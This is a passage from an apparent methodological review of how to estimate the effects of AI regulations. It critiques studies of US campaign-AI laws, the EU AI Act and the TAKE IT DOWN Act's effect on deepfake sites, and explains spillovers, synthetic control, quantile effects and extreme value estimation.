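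One model compares candidates in different states, adjusting for party, funding, incumbency and type of race. Candidates in states that required labels on AI content scored 5.7% higher for AI use than those in states with no law, and candidates in states with prohibitions scored 14.8% higher. States may have been quicker to regulate AI where campaigns used more of it, which is a more plausible explanation than the laws encouraging its use. The figure for prohibitions is based only on Texas and Minnesota, the two states that had them, so any other difference between those two and the rest could account for it.

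A two-way fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences between states, gives estimates in the opposite direction. The overall estimate is −0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), which the study describes as essentially zero. The estimate for candidates for Congress is statistically significant at −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.005), and the study describes it as modest.

Both descriptions understate the numbers. Candidates' average score in 2024 was around 0.06 in most types of race, so a fall of 0.018 would remove nearly a third of all detectable AI content, and a fall of 0.035 would remove more than half. The regression transforms the scores, but this barely changes values this small. The interval for the overall effect runs from the elimination of almost all AI content to an increase of nearly 40%, so the study did not detect an overall effect but can't rule one out. A law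 would have had to eliminate almost all detectable AI content for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect.

To show that a law makes no practical difference, an analyst has to choose the smallest effect that would matter and then rule out effects that large. If a 10% change in AI content would matter, the interval would have to fit between −0.006 and +0.006, which would require about 47 times as much data. Adding candidates would only partly help, because candidates in the same state share a law and local politics, and there are only fifty states.

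The data don't show that the laws affected federal and state candidates differently, although the study also contrasts the federal result with the lack of a detectable association in races for state office. The estimate for state candidates is −0.026 (−0.076 to 0.024), about three-quarters of the federal estimate, and its interval contains the whole federal interval.

The federal estimate is fragile. Because the regression includes a constant for each state, a state's law can contribute to the estimate only if the sample includes candidates who ran there both before and after the law took effect. All the Senate candidates ran in 2024, and the study lists only 18 House candidates from other years, all in special elections. These were in Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia in 2023, and in Arizona, Florida, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia in 2025. By the study's dates, Utah is the only one of these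 states that went from having no law to having one between its special election and November 2024.

Unless the regression includes races missing from that list, the federal result depends on a comparison involving two Utah candidates from 2023. The interval would then be far too narrow, because the usual formulas for standard errors fail when only one state changes status. The estimate is also not very stable. It stays in the same direction but nearly doubles, to −0.063, when the study uses a different record of who was covered.

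For all candidates together, 14 states changed status during the study. The laws took effect on different dates, so states that already had one could be faulty controls for states that adopted one later, as A was for B. The study reports neither event-time estimates nor results from an estimator designed for staggered adoption. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would be a natural next step, since about half the states still had no such law at the end of 2025 and could serve as controls.

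### What the laws cover and what the software detects

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cautions that its estimates are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behavior. Even in a perfect comparison of states, the outcome it measures would be broader than what most of the laws cover. At least 16 of the 26 state laws explicitly cover only deceptive content, such as a fake recording of an opponent. Most AI content in campaigns is probably more ordinary, like a chatbot's draft of a page about road repairs. If 5% of the AI content was deceptive and a law eliminated all of it, the average score would fall by only 0.003, far too little for the study to detect. The study also leaves out video, where some of the most harmful deepfakes appear.

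In addition, 24 of the 26 laws require a label but don't require campaigns to use less AI, so a candidate can comply by labeling every AI image and keep the same score. The share of AI content with a label would be a better outcome to measure. The study found one campaign website that disclosed AI use, and no disclosure in 505 posts on X whose images the software had flagged as AI-made. It doesn't test whether labeling changed when the laws took effect, which would be difficult with so few labels.

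Some of the flagged images may not have been AI-made. The study detected AI images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, which it tested on 340 images that other researchers had already classified, half of them as AI-made. The model missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, though at the test's rate of wrong flags it would have flagged about a tenth even if none were AI-made. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the non-AI images in the campaign data than in the test, but nobody knows how much smaller.

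Errors that are equally common everywhere make a law's effect look smaller. At the error rates in the test, a true fall of 10 percentage points in the share of AI images would appear as a fall of about 6. Errors that change with the law are worse. If campaigns reacted to a law by rewriting AI text until it looked human, the software would record a fall in AI use that never happened.

The regression also leaves out around 5,800 candidates, about 45% of the total, because the study found no usable content for them. Researchers collected the websites after the elections, when some had already disappeared. If campaigns that used a lot of AI were more likely to take their sites down, and did so more often in states with laws, the laws would appear to have reduced AI use.

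### Choosing a comparison for the whole EU

The AI Act covers every EU country on the same dates, so studies of it need a comparison group from outside the EU. *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, compares France with the United Kingdom and estimates that business adoption of AI is 35 percentage points lower where an AI policy exists. This is implausibly large for an effect of the Act, which imposed almost no duties in 2024.

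A comparison of two countries also can't separate the Act's effect from the effect of anything else that happened in only one of them, such as a tax credit, a change of government or a reworded survey question. Surveying more French and British companies wouldn't solve this, because there would still be only one country on each side. Ion advises further analysis over the coming years because the policy was only a year old.

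A master's thesis completed in Milan in December 2025 uses a much larger sample of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from the Crunchbase database. It compares the EU with the US from 2005 to 2023 and counts the AI Act's effects from its proposal in April 2021. It finds a significant decline in the formation of AI start-ups in the EU relative to the US, and reports that the result holds in several checks, including one that considers the rest of the world. It finds only a slight and temporary effect for the GDPR. The thesis concludes that uncertainty and expected compliance costs discouraged founders.

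The result is worth taking seriously, but it comes from a student thesis, which hasn't had the scrutiny of a journal article. The comparison is also difficult because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so 13 of the roughly 33 months after the proposal fall in the boom that followed. *Limited capital?*, a study of start-up financing in the US and Europe, notes that the US attracts most of the world's venture capital for AI while Europe gets a modest share. A constant difference in funding would cancel out, but a surge of money that went mainly to American start-ups would look like a harmful effect of the AI Act. Flat trends before 2021 would do little to rule this out, because no earlier event resembled the release of ChatGPT.

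Separate estimates for the two periods would help, because if European start-ups had already fallen behind by October 2022, ChatGPT could not be the reason, though differences in how the two regions recovered from the pandemic still could be. Researchers could also compare the EU with Switzerland or Britain, where access to capital may be closer to the EU's, or compare AI start-ups with other software start-ups within each region. Even then, founders moving from the EU to the comparison country would make the gap look too large.

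### Patents after the AI Act's proposal

Patent data appear to support the opposite conclusion. In a London School of Economics discussion paper, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared the number of applications to the European Patent Office in the main categories of AI technology in 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020. Applications from the EU were 97.9% higher, compared with 78.6% for the US and 102.3% for the rest of the world. The EU's increase was therefore about 19 percentage points larger than the US's but about 4 points smaller than the rest of the world's, so the sign of the estimate depends on the comparison group.

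Growth in 2021 is weak evidence about the law's effects. That is the only year of data after the proposal, and the law's first duties were still almost four years away. Companies filed some of that year's applications before the proposal in April, and many of the others came from research that was already under way.

To build a closer comparison, Tomić and Dragičević used a synthetic control made up of the US, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. AI's share of patents in the EU was 3.8 percentage points higher than this combination predicted. They then ran a permutation test, repeating the calculation as if each of the eleven available comparison countries in turn had been covered by the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, which gives a p-value of 0.583, so the gap was not unusual.

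This test couldn't have produced a significant result at the 5% level, because with twelve results to rank, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. A 95% confidence interval contains every effect that the test would not reject at the 5% level, so an interval based on this test would include every possible effect. The estimate is therefore compatible with the AI Act having helped innovation, harmed it or made no difference.

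Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that one year of data is too little for the synthetic control to support stronger claims about AI. They still conclude that the evidence refutes the idea that the EU's AI, data protection and green rules suppressed innovation. That conclusion is too strong for AI because, although total patents didn't fall, there might have been more of them without the Act. Their figures on research spending provide little evidence either way. After 2021, research spending as a share of the economy rose by 4.4% in the EU and 10.5% in the US, but the gap had been widening since 2005, and AI is only a small part of that spending.

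They also found that patenting shifted before April 2021, and suggest that companies were responding to earlier EU strategies and guidelines on AI. When the same kind of test shows early movement around the GDPR, they treat it as a concern about parallel trends. Early movement around either law could reflect anticipation or non-parallel trends, the ambiguity that Malani and Reif described.

The EU also increased its support for technology at about the same time as it developed its AI rules, and the two rise together so closely in the data (with a correlation above 0.95) that a regression can't separate their effects. Tomić and Dragičević therefore present their AI result as the combined effect of the rules and the support. But one of the main subsidies they name, the €43 billion Chips Act, became law only in September 2023, so it can't have directly caused a rise in patents in 2021.

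### AI in medical devices

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for effects in health care, using six years of data to test whether approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture capital changed after the EU announced the Act. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in any data source except the OECD's, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference comes from descriptive statistics and could have existed before the announcement.

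The study concludes that the announcement did not lead to significant changes in the number of approved devices in the EU, which is a weaker claim than that it had no effect. The abstract gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from it how large an effect the data could rule out. An interval for approvals from −3% to +3% would exclude the serious harm that critics of the Act predicted, but one from −40% to +40% would be compatible with a loss of more than a third of new devices.

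Another law could also have hidden an effect of the AI Act's proposal. The EU's new general rules for medical devices took full effect on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the Act. If those rules reduced approvals while better AI increased them, the total could have stayed level even if the proposal had an effect.

Data from around the announcement can't show how the Act's duties affect these devices, because the duties start only in August 2028. A manufacturer that applied for approval in 2022 did not have to meet them. Some manufacturers may have changed their plans for later devices, but those devices would not appear in the approval figures until years afterward.

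## When a rule moves activity to places it does not cover

Even a well-matched comparison group is misleading if the rule affects it too. A website that deletes illegal images may drive its users to a website abroad, and a company that changes its product for Europe may change it for everyone. Such effects on units the rule does not cover are called spillovers.

### What the subtraction gives when both groups are affected

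Let $\tau_C$ be a rule's average effect on covered units and $\tau_U$ its average effect on comparison units. Under parallel trends, difference-in-differences gives

$$\text{DiD}=\tau_C-\tau_U.$$

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves this without assuming anything about how the spillovers spread. The usual estimate is the special case in which $\tau_U$ is zero.

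In the first invented case below, a law removes 100 harmful posts a month from the sites it covers, and 80 of them reappear on sites it doesn't cover. There are as many uncovered sites as covered ones. In the second, an EU rule leads a developer to fix a fault in its chatbot that was causing 100 incidents a month in Europe and 100 in America. The developer fixes it for everyone, so both numbers fall to 40.

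| | Effect on covered units | Effect on comparison units | Estimate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts move to other sites | −100 | +80 | −180 | −20 |
| The developer changes its product worldwide | −60 | −60 | 0 | −120 |

The estimates make the law against harmful posts look nine times as effective as it was and completely miss the benefit of the EU rule. A legislature relying only on them would keep the nearly useless law against harmful posts and repeal the beneficial EU rule.

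The sign of an estimate is no more reliable than its size. Mealli and Viviens point out that an estimate of zero is compatible with no effect on anyone or with an equal effect on covered and uncovered units. A negative estimate could mean that the rule reduced harm everywhere but more among covered units, or that it increased harm everywhere but less among covered units.

Using many more comparison sites reduces the error, but the estimate still doesn't show how many posts moved. Suppose the 100 deleted posts came from 10 covered sites and the 80 displaced posts spread evenly over 80 uncovered ones. Each covered site loses 10 posts and each uncovered site gains 1, so the estimate is −11 per covered site, or −110 in total. That is close to the true effect on the covered sites, −100, but the net effect is only −20. To find the net effect, the analyst has to estimate the total effect on each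 group separately and add the two.

Randomly choosing which sites the law covers wouldn't help either, because the posts could still move. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that even in an experiment, spillovers can push the difference between the treated and control groups toward zero if they affect the control group in the same direction as the treatment affects the treated group.

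### Do AI developers comply worldwide?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for the rest of the world. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) explains that the effect can be de facto, when companies apply EU standards to everything they sell, or de jure, when other governments copy EU law. Companies are more likely to apply a standard worldwide when keeping a separate version of the product for Europe would be expensive.

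Companies such as Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, and the GDPR inspired privacy laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020. The study of venture capital by Jia and colleagues used American states as the comparison group, so if California's law also discouraged investors, the study would understate the harm that the GDPR did in Europe.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers comply with the AI Act worldwide. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to test whether the Act had set a global standard. He expected a weaker Brussels effect than the GDPR's, partly because the risks of AI are less well defined and because a few giant companies may not dominate AI as they do much of the internet. Researchers he cites disagree about how easily companies could treat Europe separately.

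Whether a rule's effects can be confined to the places it covers probably depends on what the rule requires. Developers can restrict access country by country: OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while keeping it open in France, and some chatbots reached Europe months after their American launch. Changes to how a model is trained are harder to confine to Europe, because few developers would pay to train a second model for everyone else. A summary of training data can't be confined at all, since anyone can read it once it is online. Comparing European and American users could therefore reveal the effect of a rule about access, but it would probably show no effect from a rule about training, even if the rule was effective.

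An analyst could instead compare developers that sell in the EU with developers that don't. However, most leading American developers sell there, and a company that avoids Europe probably differs from them in other ways.

### Finding comparison units that the rule does not reach

If spillovers fade with distance, an analyst can remove nearby units from the comparison group. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that this removes the bias from spillovers onto comparison units if the excluded area contains all the affected units. He also suggests dividing the area into rings, for example 0 to 20 miles and 20 to 40 miles from the covered units, and estimating the spillover in each.

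Butts uses the method to reconcile two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US program that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighborhoods. One study compared the zones with areas that had applied and been rejected, which were usually far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results could be right if the program also helped people just outside the zones, because the second study's comparison areas would have improved too.

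The method would work with other measures of distance, such as the share of users that two websites have in common. But *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing approaches in general require the researcher to specify how spillovers spread before estimating anything. A website's users can move to any other site in seconds, so it's hard to say which sites are far enough away to be unaffected. And if a developer changes its product worldwide, the change reaches users at any distance.

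Another option is to forecast each group from its own past, as in an interrupted time series. If both groups in the first invented case had been steady at 500 posts a month, comparing the actual numbers with the forecasts would give the right effects, −100 and +80. But these estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed.

### Synthetic control, step by step

A study can also measure the spillover directly by treating the places where activity may have moved as the affected units. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for deepfake pornography, using a synthetic control for each section of a website that users might have moved to.

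The analyst first assembles a donor pool of units that the event should not have affected. The next step is to choose weights $w_j$ for the donors so that their weighted average,

$$\hat Y_t(0)=\sum_j w_jY_{j,t},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1,$$

follows the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. The weights then stay fixed, and the gap between the affected unit and this average after the event is the estimated effect.

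Here is an invented example with two donors.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected section | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Donor A | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| Donor B | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| 75% A and 25% B | 50 | 55 | 57 |

The weighted average fits perfectly in the first two weeks, and the estimated effect in week 3 is 70 − 57, or 13 posts. A perfect fit over two weeks can easily happen by chance, so a real study needs a much longer period before the event. Some units can't be matched. For example, if the affected section had been busier than both donors, no weighted average of the two could have reached its level.

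To see whether a gap of 13 is unusual, the analyst can run a permutation test, as Tomić and Dragičević did for European patents. A common version calculates the following ratio for the affected unit and for each donor:

$$\frac{\text{average squared gap after the event}}{\text{average squared gap before the event}}.$$

Dividing by the gap before the event stops a donor with a poor fit from seeming affected by the event. The analyst then ranks the ratios from largest to smallest. The p-value is the real unit's rank divided by $N$, the number of units ranked.

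If the event had no effect and the units are interchangeable, each of the $N$ units has a $1/N$ chance of ranking first, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/N$. In the patent study, it was 1/12. A test at the 5% level needs at least 20 units, however large the effect, which is a serious obstacle when studying a handful of AI developers.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the shutdown as one combined event. They collected weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025 from the message board 4chan and two other sites, which they call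 Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

The table shows the average weekly gap between each section and its synthetic control in the 23 weeks after the vote. A contributor counts as newly active if they post after at least two months without posting.

| Section | Outcome | Weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
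| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

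The increases in posts are large, equal to about half of the section's average weekly posts on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the combined event moved deepfake activity to other sites rather than suppressing it.

They mark the 4chan result as significant because its p-value, 0.100, is the lowest the test could have produced. That is too generous, since an unaffected board would still rank first out of ten 10% of the time. The test had only ten units because they dropped donors whose fit before the event was much worse than the request board's.

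The results for Website B are weaker evidence of displacement than they look. Its "AI-generated" category was recent and can include pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" category, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to what the law prohibits and showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also warn that users may have changed how they tagged their posts. If users switched from the "Celebrities" tag to "AI-generated", the first category would shrink and the second would grow without any new deepfakes.

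### Was it the law?

The vote and the shutdown were a week apart, too close for weekly data to separate their effects. Suppose the law deterred 200 posts a week on Website A, while people who had lost MrDeepfakes added 937. The gap would be +737, and the law would look harmful even though it had deterred posts. If the law caused the shutdown by frightening the company that cut MrDeepfakes off, the extra 937 posts are an effect of the law too. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say nobody has confirmed this link.

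Activity on Website A also began to rise too early, before either the vote or the shutdown. It diverged from its synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April. Users may have anticipated the law, but 16 March was also the deadline for many websites to give British regulators a risk assessment under the UK's Online Safety Act. If stricter sites began removing material to prepare for that deadline, their users had a reason to move to Website A, which apparently has no formal process for removing content.

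To test this, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro backdated the event to 16 March and repeated the analysis. The average gap barely changed, from 737.1 to 762.7 posts a week and from 111.2 to 102.7 contributors. The ratio used in the permutation test became about eight times as large for both outcomes, because the weeks when Website A was already diverging no longer counted as poor fit before the event. The p-value stayed at 0.037, the lowest value the permutation test could produce.

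Backdating showed that the estimated increase did not depend on using those weeks to choose the weights. It couldn't identify the cause, because anticipation of the American law and a response to the British deadline would both begin in March. The shutdown in May can't explain the early part of the rise. It would be more useful to check whether the gap widened suddenly in the first weeks of May, which an average over 29 weeks doesn't reveal.

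An outage took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, ending only three days before the House vote. It hit the request board and the donor boards alike, but they may have recovered at different speeds. People who wanted deepfakes may have saved up their requests during the outage, which users of the other boards had no reason to do. A backlog would explain a surge in May better than a surge that lasted through September. Still, the synthetic control method assumes no major disruption to the donor pool, and the outage was one, just before the event. The board is a good measure of demand for deepfakes, since 86.1% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for them.

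Former MrDeepfakes users can't easily account for increases this large. An earlier count cited in the study found 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. It also gained about 2,560 additional newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than the total counted on MrDeepfakes. Some may be the same people returning after a break, and some may have only watched videos on MrDeepfakes before. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that there was growth beyond displacement and attribute it to rising demand.

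Better AI tools could explain much of that growth, and this is the most serious objection to attributing it to the shutdown. The donors are mostly ordinary pornography, which benefits much less from a new image generator, so the synthetic control would miss any increase due to better tools. On Website B, posts in the "AI-generated" category dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose steeply for a month. A popular new tool would fit that timing at least as well as a shutdown six weeks earlier.

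Spillovers may also affect the donors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers real intimate images published without consent, and Website B's donor pool includes categories such as "Voyeur" and "Upskirt". If the law discouraged people from posting there, the synthetic control would fall and the estimated increase in deepfakes would be too large. The estimate would be too small if MrDeepfakes users also posted in the donor sections.

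Displacement is still plausible. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking, which found that advertisements on offshore sites increased within months after two large sex-advertising sites closed. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make such images, warns that uneven enforcement lets users move to sites with less moderation. It quotes a 4chan user who, in August 2025, compared the British and American laws and told British users they were "safe for now", so at least some people were keeping close track of the laws.

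The study is good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse on these sites after the vote. It is much weaker evidence that the law increased deepfakes, and it can't show the law's net effect, because it doesn't subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes or count those that moved elsewhere, such as to private chats.

### The removal duty came later

The data end in September 2025, eight months before the law's main duty for websites began. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the criminal penalties for people who publish the images applied as soon as Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025, but platforms had another year to prepare. On 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, announced that platforms must now remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid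 request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on the sites they studied, but the law didn't yet require any.

In the week before the removal duty began, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The day after it began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools "nudify" photos of clothed people, and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The letters cited potential violations but were not formal findings. By October 2026, the agency did not appear to have taken any platform to court for breaking the duty.

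In June 2026, prosecutors used the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, and French police made an arrest in Nice. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* notes that the case did not involve the removal duty, so an analyst shouldn't count it as enforcement of that duty.

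A study of the removal duty would do better to measure how long an image stays online after a valid request than to count new posts, because a site can obey the law while users keep uploading. The June seizure could also help separate the effect of the law from the effect of losing a large site, which the MrDeepfakes study couldn't do, because this time the site disappeared about three weeks after the new duty began instead of one week after a vote. If posts on similar sites jumped in mid-June and not in late May, the loss of the site would be a more likely cause than the duty.

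## Effects on rare and severe outcomes

Most of the studies so far estimate averages, such as the number of deepfakes posted per week or the share of developers who released code on a given day. Many AI safety rules, however, aim to prevent a few very bad outcomes. The invented figures below show companies' yearly losses from AI incidents with no rule and under three possible rules.

| | Loss at 99% of companies | Loss at the worst 1% | Average loss |
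|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $19,900 |
| Rule A | $10,000 | $500,000 | $14,900 |
| Rule B | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $14,950 |
| Rule C | $4,000 | $1,500,000 | $18,960 |

Rules A and B reduce the average loss by almost the same amount, but A also halves the worst losses, while B leaves them unchanged. Rule C reduces the average loss but makes the worst losses 50% larger. An analyst who looked only at averages would rate B about as highly as A and judge C modestly successful.

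Real policies can also have opposite effects on different parts of a distribution. Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity*, reanalyzed a job training experiment under a US law, the Job Training Partnership Act. Earlier studies had found that the training raised wages in the middle of the distribution, but Sasaki and Wang estimated that it lowered them at the bottom, with statistically significant falls between the 1.9th and 2.5th percentiles.

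### Quantile treatment effects

The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that a share $\tau$ of units do not exceed, so the 0.99 quantile is the 99th percentile. Let $q_1(\tau)$ be this quantile when the rule covers everyone in a group and $q_0(\tau)$ the quantile when it covers nobody. The quantile treatment effect is

$$\delta(\tau)=q_1(\tau)-q_0(\tau).$$

For rule A, this effect is zero at the median and −$500,000 at the 99.5th percentile.

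A quantile treatment effect compares two distributions without tracking where any particular company falls in each. Suppose a rule has the following effects on three companies.

| | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | $100 million | $2 million |
| Company 2 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Company 3 | $2 million | $100 million |

Every quantile treatment effect is zero because the same three losses occur with or without the rule. But the rule spared Company 1 the worst loss, $98 million. An analyst can read a quantile effect as the effect on the company that would have been worst off only by assuming rank invariance, which means that the rule leaves the companies in the same order of losses. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and it is doubtful for a safety rule, which may help careless companies so much that they become safer than careful ones.

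Sasaki and Wang conclude that the training may have harmed the most disadvantaged people. This is a claim about individuals, so it requires the assumption of rank invariance. Without that assumption, their estimates still imply that some people ended up below a wage they would otherwise have exceeded, but those people could have come from the middle of the distribution. A legislature doesn't need the assumption if it wants to limit the worst loss regardless of who suffers it.

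The estimated effect also depends on whether the data record the cost of each incident or each company's yearly loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents cost more than $10 million, and a rule then prevents the 500 cheapest. Now 10 of the remaining 500 cost more than $10 million, so the 99th percentile of cost per incident has risen even though no incident got worse. Using each company's yearly loss avoids this problem because a company with no incidents stays in the data with a loss of zero.

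### Changes-in-changes

Difference-in-differences estimates what the average would have been without the rule. In 2006, the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens proposed a counterpart called changes-in-changes, which estimates the whole distribution. Let $F_{C,1}$ be the distribution of outcomes in the covered group before the rule, and let $F_{U,1}$ and $F_{U,2}$ be the distributions in the uncovered group before and after it. The covered group's counterfactual quantile after the rule is

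$$q_{C,2}^{0}(\tau)=F_{U,2}^{-1}\left(F_{U,1}\left(F_{C,1}^{-1}(\tau)\right)\right).$$

To apply the formula from the innermost term outward, suppose the 99th percentile of losses among covered companies was $5 million before the rule, and a $5 million loss was then at the 97th percentile among uncovered companies. After the rule, the 97th percentile among uncovered companies is $8 million, so $8 million is the counterfactual for the covered companies' 99th percentile. If their actual 99th percentile is $6 million, the rule reduced it by $2 million.

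The calculation assumes that a company's loss without the rule depends on a single hidden characteristic, its riskiness, and that riskier companies always lose more. The relationship between riskiness and loss can change over time, but it has to be the same for both groups. The distribution of riskiness within each group has to stay constant, and the covered group can't contain companies riskier than every company in the comparison group. The earlier assumptions of no anticipation and no spillover also apply. The analyst needs to assume rank invariance only when estimating effects on particular companies.

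In return, changes-in-changes gives the same counterfactual whether the analyst works in dollars or converts every loss to a logarithm and then converts the answer back. In the first invented example, the choice between dollars and logarithms could reverse the sign of a difference-in-differences estimate.

The assumptions are hard to defend for the most advanced AI. If covered developers adopt more capable models sooner than uncovered ones, their distribution of riskiness changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. Covered developers may also have had worse incidents than any uncovered developer, which leaves the formula without a comparable loss to use. Even when the two groups' losses overlap, a few hundred developers are too few to estimate the 99.99th percentile.

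### Estimating losses larger than any on record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the data, such as a flood that happens once in a thousand years. Many kinds of losses have heavy tails, meaning that for large $y$ the probability of exceeding $y$ falls roughly as a power of $y$:

$$P(Y>y)\approx C\,y^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\xi$ is the tail index. A loss twice as large is about 2.4 times as rare if $\xi$ is 0.8, and about 2.7 times as rare if $\xi$ is 0.7. The normal distribution has a tail index of zero, because its tail falls faster than any power.

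Heavy tails are another reason to be wary of averages. When $\xi$ exceeds 0.5, the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error of an average is unreliable. When $\xi$ reaches 1, the true average is also infinite, and the sample average depends largely on the biggest loss in the sample.

The usual way to estimate $\xi$ is the Hill estimator, which uses only the $k$ largest observations. With the observations sorted from largest to smallest, it is

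$$\hat\xi=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{Y_{(i)}}{Y_{(k+1)}}.$$

This is the average logarithm of how many times larger each extreme loss is than the threshold $Y_{(k+1)}$. If the threshold is $1 million and three companies lost $1.5 million, $2 million and $4 million, the estimate is about 0.83. The analyst can then extrapolate to a loss that a company exceeds with a small probability $p$:

$$Q(1-p)=Q\left(1-\frac kn\right)\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{\xi}.$$

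Suppose we have the yearly losses of 1,000 companies, and 100 of them lost more than $1 million. We want the loss that a company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding, so $k/(np)$ is $100/0.1$, or 1,000. With a tail index of 0.8, the answer is $1 million times $1{,}000^{0.8}$, or about $251 million. By the same formula, a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than about $40 million, so the $251 million estimate is well outside the data.

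Now suppose that 1,000 comparable companies under a safety rule have the same threshold but an estimated tail index of 0.7. Their estimated 1-in-10,000 loss is about $126 million, roughly half the first group's, but chance could easily explain the difference. The standard error of the Hill estimator is about $\xi/\sqrt k$, which is 0.08 for the first group and 0.07 for the second. The difference of 0.1 between the tail indices therefore has a standard error of about 0.106 and a test statistic of 0.94. The 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect on the loss runs from a fall of about 88% to a rise of about 110%. A study would need nearly 9,000 companies in each group, including nearly 900 above the threshold, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

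The analyst also has to choose $k$. A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy, and a large one brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023) recommends plotting the estimate against $k$ and using the first region where it is stable. In the paper's simulated samples of 1,000 observations, quantiles read directly from the data were badly biased when fewer than one observation was expected beyond them, while extrapolated quantiles were nearly unbiased. But the simulated data had a power-law tail, and AI losses may not.

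Sasaki and Wang have separately extended changes-in-changes to extreme quantiles, using estimators of Hill's type. If all the observed distributions have power-law tails, the formula for changes-in-changes implies that the covered group's counterfactual tail index is

$$\xi_{C,2}^{0}=\frac{\xi_{C,1}\,\xi_{U,2}}{\xi_{U,1}}.$$

The analyst therefore has to estimate three indexes for the counterfactual and a fourth for what happened under the rule. With 100 companies above the threshold for each estimate, the standard error of a counterfactual index of 0.8 is about 0.14 instead of 0.08. The confidence interval for the same apparent halving would then run from a fall of about 94% to a fourfold rise.

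### Causal estimates of the tail

Comparing two Hill estimates shows a rule's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have had the same tail. Deuber and colleagues relax this condition with what they call a causal Hill estimator. Let $X_i$ be the recorded characteristics of company $i$, such as its size and industry, and let $\hat\pi(X_i)$ be the estimated probability that a company with those characteristics comes under the rule. The tail index with the rule is then

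$$\hat\xi_1=\frac1k\sum_{i:\,Y_i>\hat q_1}\frac{D_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\log\frac{Y_i}{\hat q_1},$$

where $\hat q_1$ is a similarly weighted estimate of the threshold. If only a fifth of small companies come under the rule, each covered small company counts five times, to stand in for the four that are not covered. The tail index without the rule uses the uncovered companies, weighted by $1/(1-\hat\pi(X_i))$.

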